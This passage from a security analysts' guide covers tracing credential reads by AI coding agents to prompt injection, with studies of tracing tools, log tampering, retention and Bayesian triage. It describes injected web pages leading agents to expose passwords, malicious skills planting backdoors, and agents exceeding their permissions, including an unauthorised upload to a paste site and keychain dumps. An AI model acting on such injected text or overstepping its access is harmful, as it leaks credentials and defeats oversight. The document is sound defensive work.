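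3. It turns the request into a set of permitted steps. A prepared knowledge base adds ordinary supporting work, such as finding and reading a file before sending it.
4. It compares each successful tool call with those steps, checking the action, target and constraints.
5. It starts at the suspicious call and follows calls that failed the comparison backward through the graph, until it finds no earlier one.

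A call fails the comparison with a permitted step if any of the three checks finds a violation. AgentTracer marks the call as misaligned only if it fails the comparison with every permitted step, so a call that fits any part of the request is acceptable.

If the backward trail starts at outside material, AgentTracer reports an injection and identifies that material as the source. If the trail starts elsewhere, it classifies the deviation as a misunderstanding or an error by the agent. In the injected record above, the trail should lead from the web request to the keychain command, then to the fetched page.

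The graph is useful because an agent may alternate between the developer's task and the attacker's, so neighbouring entries can belong to different tasks and the steps of one attack can be far apart. AgentTracer found the right entry point in 91% of attacks with the graph, but in 74% when Yao and colleagues replaced it with simple time order. The figure was 64% when they skipped the list of permitted steps and asked a language model to judge each call directly. An analyst working by hand could likewise write down what the request covers before judging the commands.

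For the main test, Yao and colleagues drew 300 successful attacks from each of two collections, AgentDyn and InjecAgent. They mixed the attack logs with logs from five months of normal Codex use, which contained 1,800 user requests and 9,000 background tool calls. In 94.17% of cases, averaged over the two collections, AgentTracer identified the exact log line where the planted text entered. Path precision, the share of tool calls in a reconstructed attack that were actually part of that attack, averaged 93.56%. AgentTracer also recovered about 90% of the attackers' tool calls.

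In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, AgentTracer found the right entry point 94% of the time, while Codex found it 70% of the time when asked to trace the attack itself. Only about half of the tool calls Codex flagged were part of the attack. The researchers used deepseek-v4-flash throughout, so a stronger model might do better. Still, pasting a session record into a chatbot and accepting its first answer would be risky.

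The 9,000 background calls are a weaker test than it may seem, because AgentTracer starts with a known suspicious call and cuts the log down to one request, so it never has to examine most of them. The cut can also remove evidence, such as a malicious page that the agent read two requests before acting on it. In an extra test of attacks that carried over between sessions, AgentTracer was more than 85% accurate on 45 cases, but Yao and colleagues say that this is too few to support a general conclusion.

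More importantly, most credential alerts in triage are not injections, unlike the attacks in the test. The researchers did check 100 logs without attacks, and AgentTracer marked 13 of 369 legitimate steps (3.5%) as misaligned. But they did not run the backward trace on those logs, so nobody knows how often the complete program would attribute a harmless alert to outside text.

Even a low error rate could make most of AgentTracer's injection reports false. Suppose again that one alert in 200 is an injection, and that AgentTracer wrongly flags 1% of the others as injections (an invented figure). Among 200 alerts, it would flag about three, and about two of those would be false.

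AgentTracer also needs logs that contain the agent's reasoning, the tool results and an unaltered user request, but Cursor's ordinary transcript has no tool results. Gruber and Hilgert found that the amount of reasoning in a record depends on the model's provider, and that the providers of Claude and Gemini supply summaries of the reasoning instead of the full text. If a developer pasted in an attacker's prompt, AgentTracer would treat it as the developer's own request.

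The method covers instructions written in ordinary language but doesn't directly trace malicious code that runs inside a script. For such cases, Yao and colleagues suggest linking the agent's logs to system records. An analyst does this by hand when following a process tree up to the nearest tool call.

For now, it makes sense to use a program like this to suggest where to look. When it identifies a page or file as the source, the analyst can open that entry and check whether the text contains a request for the command that triggered the alert.

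## How far the session record can be trusted

An analyst can trace a command to its source only if the session record contains the relevant entries and nobody has changed them. The agent software may not have logged everything that happened, or someone may have altered or deleted the record. Even a complete, unaltered record can fit more than one explanation. The analyst should check for each problem separately, because evidence that solves one may be useless for another. For example, EDR events can fill many gaps in a record, but they can't show which of two web pages influenced the model.

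### What one tool call leaves out

A session record has one entry per tool call, however much the command does. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs a helper script, which then reads SSH keys and uploads them. The agent's log contains the command that started the script, but not the files the script read or the hosts it contacted.

AgentSpy is a program that runs a coding agent in an isolated virtual machine. It records network traffic and system calls (requests to the operating system, such as to open a file) from the agent and every process it starts. In one test, an agent had to find made-up entries in a bibliography. The agent's log showed a piece of code as a single action, but AgentSpy recorded the code contacting a reference database 35 times to look up seven titles.

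The researchers also built an attack on the same task, in which a script uploaded the user's private keys and then ran the check the user expected. The agent's log would show one successful tool call, while the system calls would show a program opening a private key and connecting to an outside server.

EDR events can supply much of this missing detail on a developer's laptop. The analyst should also save a copy of any script the agent ran, since someone may edit it later.

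Bühler and colleagues tested whether fixed rules applied to system calls could detect attacks. The rules cover reading secrets, changing files outside the project, running untrusted programs or gaining privileges, and contacting hosts that the task doesn't need. The test used five malicious skills, one each for data theft, data destruction, denial of service, malware and a backdoor. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Codex ran each task five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it, for 50 runs.

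AgentSpy detected four of the five attack categories and raised no false alarms. Codex carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with a malicious instruction, and AgentSpy caught 14 of those. The four it missed were all backdoors, in which a script added an attacker's address to the project's Git settings. The change stayed inside the project and Codex never sent any code to the address, so no rule applied.

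Only 32 of the 50 runs could have produced a false alarm, because the other 18 contained an attack. Even if those 32 runs were independent, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true rate as high as 9%. They also came from just five tasks and one agent.

The test compared attacks with ordinary tasks, not with requests to use a credential, which is the bigger limitation for credential alerts. AgentSpy's rule for private keys checks which file a program opened, so it would raise the same alert if the developer had asked the agent to inspect the key. The network rule could help if the agent then sent the key to an unknown host, but an analyst can already look for that in EDR events. The test is good evidence that system calls reveal actions missing from an agent's log, but it doesn't show that system calls can distinguish a developer's request from an injection.

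### Who can change the record

Anthropic states that file permissions are the only protection for Claude Code's transcripts. According to *Lab Notes* (2026), a blog post on Claude Code's logs as forensic evidence, the logs have no append-only mode and no way to detect tampering. Kramer notes more generally that a program running as the user can often access the files agents leave behind. Such programs include malware running under the developer's account and, unless a sandbox prevents it, shell commands run by the agent itself.

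A small edit to the session record could reverse the conclusion. Removing the planted paragraph from a saved web page would make an injection look like the agent's own choice, and adding a message in the developer's name would make it look like a request. The developer could also make such an edit, perhaps to hide a breach of company policy. Deleting the whole file is easier than editing it convincingly, so deletion is probably more common.

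Gruber and Hilgert describe a check for OpenClaw, which keeps runtime logs separately from its session transcripts. When a tool starts or finishes, the runtime log records the ID of the tool call, and the transcript should contain the same ID. A call that appears in the log but not in the transcript suggests tampering. An analyst could make the comparison as follows:

1. Copy the runtime logs from `/tmp/openclaw` before anyone restarts OpenClaw, because it deletes logs more than 24 hours old when it starts.
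2. List the tool-call IDs that the logs contain for the period around the alert.
3. Search for each ID in the main transcript, in subagents' transcripts and in files with `.deleted` in their names. OpenClaw renames a deleted transcript instead of erasing it.
4. Investigate any ID that is still missing, starting with the log entries around it.

Each transcript entry also refers to the one before it, so a careless deletion leaves a reference to a missing entry. A careful intruder could repair that reference and edit the runtime log as well, since the transcript and the log may be under the same account. A clean result is therefore mainly evidence against crude tampering.

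For Claude Code and Codex, process events can replace the runtime log in this comparison. If the agent ran a shell command, the EDR record should contain a matching process, and events that have already left the laptop are usually harder for an intruder to change. A process with no matching tool call doesn't prove tampering, though, because the agent software may have started it for its own housekeeping.

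EDR file events can also show which process opened the session file for writing. The agent software normally writes this file itself, so if a text editor or script opened it for writing, especially after the alert, an analyst should find out why.

### How long records last

Most analysts will open a session record within days of an alert, when it should still exist. Retention matters more when someone uses a stolen password months later and the analyst has to work backward. The table lists the default retention periods as of late 2026, or the most recent ones published.

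| Record | Default retention | What can remove it sooner or prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code transcripts on the developer's machine | 30 days | A shorter retention setting, the `claude purge` command, or a setting that stops Claude Code from writing transcripts |
| Transcripts of sessions started or last continued in Claude Desktop or Cowork | No age limit in current versions | An age limit set by the developer or company |
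| Anthropic's server copy for commercial customers | 30 days | A zero-retention agreement |
| Codex's local history | No age limit in OpenAI's configuration guide | A setting that turns history off, or a size cap that drops the oldest entries |
| Cursor's cloud agent sessions | No set limit as of mid-2026 | Users could archive sessions but not delete them themselves |
| OpenClaw's runtime logs | 24 hours | A person or program deleting them |

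Anthropic explains that Claude Code deletes old transcripts in a background sweep that runs at most once per session, so a transcript can last longer than 30 days if the developer stops using Claude Code. The analyst should check the retention setting before assuming that a three-day-old transcript still exists, because the period can be as short as one day.

If the local file is gone, a server copy might help, but the developer's company would still have to obtain it. Anthropic's standard retention period for Team, Enterprise and API customers is 30 days. *Retention of cloud agent sessions* distinguishes Cursor's cloud agents, whose transcripts Cursor stores, from its ordinary editor.

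Local Cursor transcripts can disappear without anyone deleting them. In the forum thread *Chat history gone after PC restart*, a user found the transcript files empty after a reboot, and a reply called this a known issue and said there was no server copy. According to *All chat history dissapears after remote use*, an update can also make chats seem lost by overwriting the index that Cursor uses to list them, though the conversations often remain in its database. The analyst should check the database before recording that a conversation is gone.

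An analyst can judge whether a missing Claude Code transcript is suspicious by checking the other transcripts from the same project. If older ones are still there and only the one from the time of the alert is missing, age doesn't explain the loss. Companies that collect Claude Code's telemetry can also check its `retention_sweep` event, which records how many transcripts each sweep deleted. If a file disappeared between two sweeps that deleted nothing, something else removed it.

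Prompt lists can preserve part of a lost session. Intrinsec, a security company, found that each entry in Codex's `history.jsonl` contains a session ID, a time and the text of the user's prompt, but not the model's response. An ID with no matching transcript points to a missing session, and the prompt may still show what the developer asked for. Claude Code's purge command removes a project's prompts from Claude Code's prompt list as well as deleting its transcripts. If a transcript is gone but the prompts remain, that command probably wasn't the cause.

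### What the model had in front of it

An analyst with a complete, unaltered session record can see what the agent read and what it did next, but still has to infer which text led to the command.

OpenClaw doesn't store the exact context window it sends to the model. Gruber and Hilgert could reconstruct parts of it from transcripts, memory files and settings, but some of these may have changed by the time an investigator copies them. Claude Code's transcripts can include more, such as the system prompt (standing instructions from the agent software), the tool definitions and the project instruction files that Claude Code loaded.

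In a long session, an agent may replace earlier parts of the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. The transcript would still contain a web page that the agent read in the morning, but by afternoon the model might have only a sentence about it, or nothing. OpenClaw marks compaction in its transcripts. An analyst who finds such a mark between a suspicious page and the credential read should check whether the summary kept the planted instruction.

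The agent's displayed reasoning often includes a reason for the next command, but Gruber and Hilgert warn against relying on it. They cite evaluations, some by model providers, in which the reasoning that models displayed often left out cues that had shaped their answers.

In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked agents in a simulated bank to list the inputs behind each action before taking it. In four attack runs, an agent read planted text and later broke the authorisation rules. At the first forbidden action, its list always left out the input containing the planted text, although it had cited that input earlier in two of the runs. All four runs used one small model on one task, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

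If the agent refers to a page's instruction in its reasoning, that is useful evidence that the page influenced the command. But the page may have caused the command even if the agent mentions only a failed login. AgentTracer has the same weakness because it uses the agent's stated reasons to connect a tool call to its source.

An action can look like an attack when no attacker was involved. Bühler and colleagues mention a case OpenAI disclosed in which an agent uploaded data to a public paste site without authorisation. The agent already had the correct data on its own machine, but uploaded it to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. In the keychain example, then, sending the password to an unfamiliar site wouldn't prove injection unless the fetched page contained that site's address.

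### Why rerunning the prompt does not settle it

If an analyst gives the agent the same prompt again to see whether it reads the password, the result can change from run to run. When Gruber and Hilgert repeated a request for a reminder under the same conditions, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks. They attribute this to chance in the model's output, slight variations in the context, and different responses from outside services.

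An agent's commands can vary widely between runs of the same task. In the AgentSpy study, the same agent and model did the bibliography task three times and passed every test each time. It used the download program `curl` 32 times in one run and not at all in the other two.

Attack outcomes also vary. Codex ignored or failed to carry out the malicious instruction in 7 of the 25 attack runs, including one of the five backdoor runs. An analyst who repeated the test and got that result might wrongly clear the skill.

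To find out whether a piece of planted text had caused an incident, Yun and colleagues repeated the case twice with the text and twice without it. The incident didn't recur in any of the four runs, so they couldn't tell whether removing the text made a difference.

Even several reruns can leave the cause of an alert uncertain. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a one-in-five chance of looking up the deployment password on its own in a run without planted text. Five such runs would miss this behaviour about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If the lookup did appear, the analyst would know that the agent can do this on its own, but not whether it did so on the day of the alert.

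The analyst may also be unable to restore the original conditions for a rerun, because the web page may have changed, the server may now accept the login, or the agent may have saved new memories. Reruns are still useful for testing whether a page can steer an agent, provided the analyst uses an isolated machine with fake credentials, since a rerun on the developer's laptop could repeat the theft.

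### When an AI system reads the log

Session records are long, so an analyst may want to ask a language model where an instruction came from. Yun and colleagues tested a narrow version of that task in their main experiment. They gave two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, evidence from 64 saved actions by the banking agents. The models had to find the earlier records that contained a particular value, such as an account number, and then identify which of those records the agent had cited.

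The agents cited their inputs by short IDs such as `in-3`. In one example, an agent read a bill, sent money to the account on it and cited `in-3`. A reader could see the account number in the bill. But without a table linking IDs to records, the reader couldn't know that `in-3` meant the bill, however likely that was, so the correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient.

The answer depended on this table in 28 cases. When the researchers withheld it, Sonnet still named a source in 26 of them and happened to be right in 22. Luna named a source in 21 and was right in 12. Sonnet had found every location of the relevant values in all 64 cases, so its problem was not a failure to search the log.

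Getting 22 out of 26 guesses right is a good enough record for choosing which entry to open first. But the four wrong answers looked as definite as the others, and an analyst who copied them into a case file would be recording sources that nobody had established. Asking another model for a second opinion wouldn't reliably fix this. In 11 cases both models made the same unsupported guess and were right, so an analyst could mistake their agreement for evidence.

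Both models did much better with the table. Sonnet gave a supported, correct answer in 24 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21, though both still made unsupported claims in a few. A simple program that matched text and looked up IDs handled all 64 cases correctly, with or without the table, because its rules specified when to leave a question open.

The study used one simulated bank, 13 kinds of task and one response per model in each condition. Newer models may do better, and the researchers didn't test human investigators, who might also guess. The 26-out-of-28 result came from cases chosen because the answer was unavailable, so it isn't a general error rate for AI log analysis.

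Still, analysts often face the same kind of gap, such as when a Cursor transcript lists a web page without its text. If asked where the next command came from, a model could easily name that page and might be right, but nobody could confirm it from the transcript.

The log can also mislead a model that reviews it. Bühler and colleagues, citing earlier research, warn that text in a tool result can influence an AI judge. A model reviewing the injected keychain record would also read the attacker's paragraph and might repeat its explanation or follow its instructions.

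The analyst should give the reviewing model a copy of the log but no access to credentials, the network or tools that can act on the company's systems. The prompt should allow "the evidence does not show this" as an answer and ask the model to cite the log entry and quote the exact words that support each claim. The analyst can then use an ordinary text search to confirm that the words are in the log, and read the entry in context. These checks catch invented quotations and missing links in the evidence, but the analyst still has to decide whether the quoted text caused the command.

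### Checking the two records against each other

The EDR record can confirm that a command in the session record ran. It can also show when the command ran, under which account and, if the command started a script, what the script did. If the session record contains a tool call for `security` but the EDR software recorded no such process, the command may never have started, the EDR software may have missed it, or someone may have invented the entry.

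The session record can link a process to a particular tool call and show what the agent had read beforehand. It can also correct a misleading process tree, for instance by showing that a command that looks like an intruder's matches a developer's detailed request. But if an intruder could have edited the record, that match needs support from another source.

A match between the session record and the process events confirms the command and its time, but not the developer's request. In the requested version of the keychain alert, both records contain the command at 14:05:09, but the verdict depends on the developer's message at 14:04:51, which appears only in the session record. Someone could have added that message afterwards without affecting the match.

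The analyst has to check the message against other evidence. If the developer described it before seeing the record, the analyst can compare the two. EDR file events may show whether anything except the agent software wrote to the session file. If the company already collects telemetry from OpenAI's Codex, the analyst can also look up the event for each prompt, which gives the prompt's length even when its text is hidden. There is good reason to suspect an edit if a message in the session record has no such event or has a different length. Tamper-evident logging would make this check easier, but the company has to set it up before the alert.

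## Reaching a verdict when the evidence is incomplete

Some credential alerts stay unexplained even after the analyst has called the developer and compared the session record with the EDR record. The transcript may leave out the relevant web page, or someone may have deleted the whole file. The analyst still has to decide what to do about the password and, separately, what to write in the case file. The password decision can come first.

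### Containment before the verdict

Containment limits what a thief could still do, so it becomes less useful with every hour, while a verdict on what has already happened can usually wait a day with little loss. Some containment measures are also easy to undo. Palo Alto Networks' *MDE*, an automated procedure for handling false positives from Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, includes a step that releases an isolated machine, which implies that some teams isolate first and learn later that nothing was wrong.

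Analysts sometimes label an alert benign because it needs no further response. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that handles an organisation's alerts. On seven tickets, the assistant drafted a verdict of "malicious" and the analyst chose "benign". Only one of the seven was a clear error by the assistant. In other cases, the analysts had closed the ticket as benign because the network's defences had already dropped the traffic. Dropped traffic is a good reason to stop investigating that connection, but it isn't evidence that the program behind it was harmless.

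The opposite mistake is to replace a password as a precaution and then write "credential compromised" in the file, treating the replacement as evidence of a compromise. The file should list the replacement as a precaution.

Intezer, a company whose software triages alerts automatically, records an alert's verdict separately from the decision to close it. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) reports that the software gave 79.8% of AI-related alerts a benign verdict but closed 81.7% of them without showing them to anyone. If both figures cover the same alerts, it closed at least 1.9% despite a verdict of suspicious or malicious, which would be about 1,400 alerts. There may be good reasons for that, such as a customer already knowing the cause of a recurring alert, but it means a closed alert was not necessarily judged benign.

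### How many of these alerts are attacks

Fishbein's article also has some of the few published figures on how alerts from AI tools turn out. Intezer reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from its customers, of which roughly 73,000 (0.43%) were AI-related. Their number rose by 685% between February and June 2026, which is nearly an eightfold increase. Intezer sorted them into three groups:

- 94.1% were noise, meaning legitimate activity that triggered a rule written before AI agents existed.
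- 5.8% were genuine risks.
- 0.02% were real attacks.

The last figure comes to about 15 alerts. Fishbein writes that none of them was a compromise caused by a company's own AI agent. The attacks she describes were phishing emails that used AI companies' names as bait.

Intezer's "5.8% genuine risk" refers to unsafe use without a confirmed compromise, so it is not the share of alerts in which someone had hijacked an agent. The main example, which involves no prompt injection, is an agent running in permission bypass, and the developer was doing legitimate work in every sample Intezer examined. In another example, also without a prompt injection, an agent dumped the entire macOS keychain into a temporary file to get one token. As published, the command lacks the option that decrypts the items, so it may have exposed less than Fishbein suggests.

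The figures describe one vendor's customers, and a single customer can distort them. One rule at one company produced 55% of the alerts with a "critical" verdict, after a coding agent used a Windows program for unpacking files. Intezer also sells a remedy for noisy alerts, so it has an interest in finding them. An average across all AI-related alerts may also differ greatly from the rate for any one rule. Among the noisiest rules, the benign share of alerts ranged from 77% to 99%, with one exception at 37%.

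I would expect the count of attacks to be too low, if anything.

Intezer often had to judge from context. In one case, Cursor dumped the memory of a running process, which can contain passwords, and Fishbein concludes that Cursor was probably trying to finish a debugging task. The article gives the process tree but no prompt or session record, and text planted by an attacker could have led to the same commands. Intezer may therefore have classed a few injections as noise or risk, though probably not many.

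### The keychain alert in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move an analyst's estimate. In its simplest form it uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

```
odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio
probability             = odds / (1 + odds)
```

Every input in the following example is an assumption. The example compares an injection with a developer's request, and it starts with a 5.8% chance of injection. That treats every one of Intezer's genuine risks as an injection, which is certainly too high, but it makes a cautious starting point. (The earlier illustrations used one in 200.) Each line applies one piece of evidence to the same starting odds:

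```
Starting odds                        0.058 / 0.942           = 0.0616     5.8%
Same process event either way        0.0616 × 1              = 0.0616     5.8%
Developer doesn't remember asking    0.0616 × (0.95 / 0.40)  = 0.146       13%
Item first named in a fetched page   0.0616 × 20             = 1.23        55%
Developer's prompt names the item    0.0616 × 0.05           = 0.0031     0.3%
```

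The process event has a ratio of 1, for the reasons given earlier, so it leaves the estimate at 5.8%.

The example assumes that if the agent had followed planted text, 95% of developers would not remember asking for the action, since they never did. It assumes that 40% would forget a request they really made. The resulting probability of an attack is 13%, so a developer's failure to remember justifies further investigation but little more.

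The other two lines require the session record. In the two records worked through earlier, the name `deploy-prod` first appeared in the project's own script. If it had first appeared in a web page the agent fetched, the assumed ratio would be 20, and no higher because the page could be the company's own documentation. The ratio for a prompt that names the credential is 0.05 rather than zero because the developer may have pasted the prompt from somewhere else.

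The 13% estimate leaves out agents that look up the password on their own initiative, whose developers also have no request to remember. If half of the harmless reads happened this way, about 68% of developers with a harmless alert would fail to remember asking, and the estimate would rise only to 8% instead of 13%. If nearly all harmless reads did, the analyst would learn almost nothing from a developer's failure to remember.

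### Counting the same evidence twice

An analyst can multiply the ratios for two pieces of evidence only if the two are independent under each explanation. A failed memory and a fetched page are not independent. Once the record shows that the developer never typed the item's name, the analyst should expect them not to remember typing it. The estimate should therefore stay close to 55%, rather than rise to the 75% chance of injection that comes from multiplying both ratios (0.0616 × 2.375 × 20).

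Counting several traces of one event as separate evidence causes a bigger error. The fetched page may appear in the transcript, in the EDR software's network events and in a browser cache. Multiplying the odds by 20 for each of these three traces would raise the probability from 5.8% to 99.8%, although the analyst has learned only one fact, that the agent read the page. For each new item, the analyst should ask how much more likely it is under one explanation than the other, given everything already in the file.

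The same goes for a colleague's opinion. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems for investigating incidents, gives typical figures for experienced analysts under time pressure: they catch 85–90% of real attacks and correctly dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. At those rates, an independent verdict of "benign" would lower the probability of an attack from 5.8% to about 1%. But a colleague who has only looked at the same process tree adds no new evidence.

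Missing evidence usually shouldn't change the estimated probability of an attack. If Cursor's transcripts never contain tool results, their absence is equally likely whether the alert came from a developer's request or an attack. But if someone deleted a file an hour after the alert, that should raise the estimate, because an intruder has more reason than the developer to delete it.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested five AI approaches on 1,247 alerts and found that they tended to dismiss attacks when they had retrieved no records. Depending on the approach, at least one search came back empty in 97 to 208 of the 225 attack investigations. The researchers' own system, AIDA, had an empty search in only ten, and it escalated 23 of the 26 attacks that all five others had missed. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга*, a Russian article on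 AI investigators, writes that if the network log never arrived, the investigator doesn't know whether the program contacted an outside server.

### When acting is worth the cost

A 13% chance of injection sounds low, and an analyst might take it as permission to wait. Whether that is sensible depends on what waiting could cost. A simple rule is to act when

```
probability of injection × loss the action would avoid > cost of the action
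```

Suppose that a stolen deployment password would cause 200 hours of avoidable work, that replacing it takes one hour, and that isolating the laptop would lose 20 hours of work. Replacing the password is then worthwhile if the chance of injection is above 1/200, or 0.5%, and isolating the laptop is worthwhile if that chance is above 20/200, or 10%.

When the process event is the only evidence, the probability of an attack is 5.8%, and the analyst should replace the password but leave the laptop connected. At 13% the rule also supports isolating the laptop, but at 8%, the estimate that allows for improvising agents, it doesn't. Replacing the password is therefore justified either way, but the decision to isolate depends on a guess about how often agents improvise.

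The 10% threshold also assumes that isolation would avoid the full 200 hours of loss. If replacing the password has already removed three quarters of that loss, isolation can save only the remaining 50 hours and is worthwhile only if the probability of an attack is above 40%. An analyst who has replaced the password would therefore isolate the laptop if the probability were 55%, as it is after finding the item's name in a fetched page, but not if it were 13%.

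Changing what is at stake matters just as much:

| Assumption | Replace the password above | Isolate the laptop above | Decision at 5.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.5% | 10% | Replace only |
| The password opens customer data, and the loss is 2,000 hours | 0.05% | 1% | Replace and isolate |
| The password opens a test system, and the loss is 20 hours | 5% | Never | Replace, but only just |
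| Many services share the password, and replacing it takes 16 hours | 8% | 10% | Neither yet |

In the last row, gathering more evidence is worth the time. Elastic says a manual investigation of an alert in its own SOC takes about 30 minutes, though a long agent session may well take longer. Reviewing the session record for half an hour could move the estimate to 0.3% or 55%, and either figure would settle whether to do the 16 hours of work. In the original example, the analyst has little reason to wait for the record, because waiting could save at most one hour's work.

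The starting estimate is the weakest number in the example, so it is worth trying others:

| Evidence | Start at 5.8% | Start at 0.5% | Start at 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process event only | 5.8% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| Developer doesn't remember asking | 13% | 1.2% | 0.05% |
| Item first named in a fetched page | 55% | 9% | 0.4% |
| Developer's prompt names the item | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.001% |

The last column uses Intezer's rate for real attacks of every kind. At that rate, the possibility of injection alone doesn't justify an hour's work, even with the fetched page as evidence. An analyst who accepts the rate needs stronger evidence, which a session record can supply. If the page contains an address and an instruction to display the password, and the agent then sends the password to that address, the likelihood ratio might be 10,000. That would raise the probability from 0.02% to about 67%.

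The rule also covers only the harm from an injection. If the agent printed the password into a transcript that other people can read, the company may want to change the password even if the probability of an injection is only 0.001%.

### A tunnel that Elastic could not explain

Sometimes an analyst has plenty of evidence and still can't reach a verdict. Mika Ayenson of Elastic describes a case from July 23, 2026, in which two separate searches led to the same developer's Mac. One started with a process under Claude Code that had contacted a web domain with a poor reputation, and the other with an alert about an AI tool that was setting up programs to restart automatically.

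The Mac had been producing alerts for days. On July 20, Elastic's software flagged VPN and tunnel programs as malicious, which often happens with legitimate ones. On July 21, a Python script in a temporary folder contacted an analytics service, apparently to retrieve data. The same day, the file utility `cat` accessed Claude's memory file for a project. The agent may have been updating its own notes, but an analyst looking for planted text would want to read that file. On July 22, the number of programs started by AI tools spiked.

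The main events occurred on July 23, in sessions that included permission-bypass flags. A shell under Claude Code repeatedly tried the login page at a public tunnel address until the page responded. (A tunnel service gives a program on a laptop a public web address without changing the firewall.) The shell then sent a user name and password and retrieved a spending summary. A similar sequence at another tunnel address retrieved figures on spending and advertisements. The session also started a tunnel from the laptop through Cloudflare, and Elastic's software flagged a program for a third tunnel service, ngrok.

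Finally, the session installed LaunchAgents, settings files that make macOS start programs automatically. One ran a watchdog every 60 seconds, and others appeared to keep the application and its tunnels running after a restart.

Elastic gives two possible explanations. Somebody may have been using the agent to run a private dashboard and reach it from elsewhere, and the logins were to test whether it worked. Or somebody may have been using the agent to gain lasting access to an application that wasn't theirs.

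The most suspicious details don't distinguish well between these readings. Malware often contacts its server in a loop, but so does a script that waits for a web page to load. Some status messages were in Russian, but a Russian-speaking developer would also write them that way. The LaunchAgents for a server, three kinds of tunnel helper and the watchdog had related names, and the session's search for running programs seemed to concern the same application. On balance, this looks more like a home-made dashboard than an intrusion. But an intruder with access to the agent could have built the same thing, so Elastic was right not to declare the case benign.

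The developer's account or the session record might have settled whether the alert reflected a request or an attack. A typed message such as "make the dashboard reachable from my phone" would be strong evidence of a request. Elastic's article relies on endpoint telemetry and includes neither the developer's account nor the session record.

The password and the tunnel needed containing whether the developer or an attacker was behind them. The password was readable on the command line and therefore in the EDR record, and the tunnel could expose an administrative application to the internet. A reasonable response would be to copy the LaunchAgents and the session record, close the tunnels, replace the password and then ask the developer whether they had requested the activity. If the dashboard turned out to be legitimate, the developer would lose a few hours. Elastic also recommends keeping such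 alerts at high severity even when Claude or Cursor is in the process tree.

Elastic reviewed three shorter cases on other machines. In one, Claude Code used Python and a macOS scripting tool to write and rerun JavaScript in a temporary folder. In another, Claude Code was running with permission checks bypassed. It downloaded an unsigned program, tried to remove the mark that macOS puts on downloads, and tested whether it could change a file that runs whenever a shell opens.

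In the third case, endpoint controls blocked the keychain dump under Cursor, so there was probably no password to replace. Fishbein's example of an agent that dumped a whole keychain to read one token makes an innocent explanation more believable. It also suggests that this account's earlier guess, that a full dump is ten times as likely under injection as under a request, may be too high once improvising agents are included.

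### What an undetermined verdict should contain

Elastic's advice to record both readings works for the constructed alert too. Suppose the agent was Cursor, its transcript lists a web page without the text, and the page has changed since. The case file might then read:

```
Alert:      Accurate. security displayed deploy-prod at 14:05.
Cause:      Undetermined.
Reading 1:  The agent chose the lookup after the login failed at 14:02.
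Reading 2:  Text on a web page opened at 14:04 led the agent to run it.
Missing:    The page as it was at 14:04. Cursor saved no tool results.
Done:       Analyst replaced the password at 15:10. Laptop left connected.
Reopen if:  Someone uses the old password, or the page turns up in another case.
```

This takes a few minutes to write, but the next analyst can use it. "Probably benign, user confirmed" would be quicker to write, but it wouldn't mention the second interpretation or the missing page.

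Commercial tools already let analysts record an inconclusive verdict. Microsoft Sentinel requires analysts to classify an incident when they close it, and "Undetermined" is one of the options. Expel's *Investigation Alert and Incident Selections* offers "Inconclusive" for cases without enough evidence for a strong call either way. Sentinel has no classification for an action the agent chose by itself. The nearest is "Benign Positive – suspicious but expected", which fits poorly when nobody expected the action, so the analyst should add the real cause in the notes.

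### The pressure to close

Few teams have time to treat every ambiguous alert like Elastic's tunnel. Antipov cites a Vectra AI survey of 1,450 security specialists, in which organisations reported nearly 3,000 alerts a day and left 63% of them unaddressed. Antipov points out that these are the respondents' own estimates and that Vectra sells detection tools. Elastic markets AlertZero, its set of AI features for working through alerts, as the security equivalent of an empty inbox.

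Fishbein makes a serious case for closing alerts quickly. If more than nine in ten AI-related alerts are noise, an analyst who spends a morning on each will miss the one that matters. Fishbein adds that a team exhausted by false alarms is less likely to notice a real exposure such as an open tunnel.

A triage process built for speed can make it harder to reach an honest verdict of "undetermined", as Elastic's own SOC shows. Maggie Musquez, an engineer at Elastic, describes a system in which three AI agents study an alert and write a summary. The summary must be written for a reader "who has 5 seconds", with "no hedging". An analyst can then accept the AI's verdict, fill in the closing notes and close the case by clicking one button in the team's chat. Those instructions leave little room for two readings of an alert, although Elastic's researchers recommend recording both.

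Musquez reports that the AI's verdicts went from 60% to 92% correct after the team gave the agents more context, including the closing reasons from the past 30 days of cases under the same rule. "Correct" means that the AI agreed with the analyst who closed the case. The added context probably helped a great deal, since analysts had been ignoring the earlier summaries. But when analysts can agree with one click, they may sometimes do so because it is easy.

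*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) found that analysts looked less carefully at emails an AI had judged harmless, and agreed with that judgement much more often than analysts in the control group did. The researchers concluded that there was little point in showing people those emails. That may be reasonable for phishing, where most of the evidence is in the email itself. But with a credential alert, the decisive text is often in a session record that nobody has opened yet.

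Elastic's system also instructs its agents to treat past analysts' closing reasons as the truth. If an analyst closes an injection as benign, that mistake becomes part of the evidence on the next alert from the same rule. A history of 48 false positives in 50 alerts provides a useful starting estimate, but it can't show whether today's alert is also a false positive. An analyst who has already used that history to set the estimate shouldn't count it again as evidence.

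A workable compromise is to let analysts close an alert as "undetermined" once they have completed containment and recorded which evidence is missing. Antipov distinguishes closing an alert from finishing an investigation, and the cause can remain unresolved after the alert is closed. Requiring both steps also makes it harder to use "undetermined" just to close an alert quickly.

### A decision sequence

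For a credential read under a coding agent, the analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Confirm that the read happened, and find out what the credential opens and where the output could have gone.
2. Compare the likely loss with the cost of each containment step, using a cautious starting estimate. Take the steps that already pay, without waiting for the developer.
3. Copy the session record and any other evidence that might disappear.
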